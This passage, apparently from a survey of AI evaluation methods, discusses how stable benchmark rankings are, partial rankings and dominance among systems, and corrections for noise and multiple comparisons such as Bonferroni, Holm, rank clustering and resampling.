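Zhang and Hardt measured whether benchmarks with more disagreement between tasks also have less stable rankings. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would reorder them most. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved half the greatest possible distance or more.

Those movements are less dramatic than they sound. Seven of the 11 benchmarks had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models, and half the greatest distance was two places. The search also looked for the worst case rather than a typical one.

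More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of .50 or .61, depending on how the researchers measured instability. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they instead replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, and the correlations were higher, at .77 and .96. But replacing answers shrinks the differences between models on a task, which has much the same effect as lowering the task's weight. It therefore tests sensitivity to weights, which we would expect to be greatest when tasks disagree.

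### Keeping the ranking partial

An evaluator doesn't have to produce a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether majority voting gives one and, if not, whether a single system beats all the others. If neither is true, they report the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. A user can then choose from this group by whatever matters most to them, such as accuracy.

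Of the 80 OpenML datasets, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave an overall winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that left out at least one classifier. A shortlist is often enough for someone choosing a system, because they don't need to know the order of the weaker ones.

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, leave incomparable systems unordered throughout. They compared three optimizers, methods for training neural networks, on eight training problems. On each problem, one optimizer ranked above another only if it dominated the other on final performance and speed. This gave eight partial orders.

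The researchers looked for the most typical of these orders instead of averaging them. They took small groups of the observed orders and identified which orders lie "between" the members of each group. An order lies between the members if it contains every comparison they all share and only comparisons found in at least one of them. An order's depth is the weighted share of groups whose members it lies between. The most typical order had a depth of .65, and the least typical .29.

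The least typical partial order came from training an older kind of network on *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer outperformed two improved versions of it. A single average would have hidden this exception, though with only eight problems, one unusual result may just be noise. Evaluators of language models could likewise build one partial order for each type of prompt, to find out whether a system that usually dominates stops doing so on, say, legal questions.

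### Noise and multiple comparisons

Every method so far treats the scores as exact. If two systems are really equal on two aspects and the errors are independent, there is a 50% chance that one will appear to dominate the other, by the same formula, 2^(1 − *k*). Halo would make false dominance more common.

Noise can also hide real dominance. Suppose A is much better than B on four aspects and equal on the fifth. Noise will put B ahead on the fifth half the time, and the two systems will then look incomparable. To avoid this, an evaluator can ignore deficits below a margin, such as 0.1 points. But margins can create cycles, just as treating near-ties as ties did for lexicographic order.

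The risk of false findings grows with the number of aspects, and it grows much faster when we compare every pair of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so comparing them on five aspects takes 225 tests. If all the systems were equal, we would expect about 11 false differences at the 5 percent level. The remedy described earlier, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.02 percent here.

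Holm's method controls the same overall risk as Bonferroni but is less strict, so it finds every difference that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with .05/225, the second with .05/224 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

The choice of correction for multiple testing can change which rule for picking winners is preferred. Pan and colleagues tested seven such rules in HUMAINE and required each to contradict participants' overall choices less than 2.5 percent of the time, after allowing for noise. Choosing the model that won more aspects narrowly failed under the Bonferroni correction but passed under Holm. Because this rule decided more comparisons than any other, it would have been preferred under Holm.

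An evaluator testing whether one system is better than another on every aspect doesn't need to correct for the number of aspects, because the system has to pass every test, not just one. An evaluator who compares many pairs of systems still has to correct for the number of pairs. A system that really is better on every aspect may still fail at least one test. If each of five independent tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all five do is .8⁵, or about 33 percent.

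Even after these corrections, many systems with neighboring ranks will be too close to separate. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues found a clear leader, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best overall, but could not separate many of the lower-ranked models. Evaluators should report such systems as a cluster, as translation researchers do, and should cluster them separately for each aspect, because systems that tie on clarity may differ on correctness.

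Systems can be hard to divide into clusters. Suppose three systems score 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0 for clarity, and only gaps of at least 0.3 are significant. The first is significantly better than the third, but the second is not significantly different from either, so it doesn't clearly belong with one or the other. One solution is to give each system a range of ranks based on how many others are significantly better or worse. The first then ranks 1–2, the second 1–3 and the third 2–3.

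When a method combines several aspects, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test questions and repeating the calculation. Gordienko and colleagues did this 10,000 times per subject for accuracy, time and length, using the cases where majority voting had given a full ranking. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of the samples, but the entire ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 percent.
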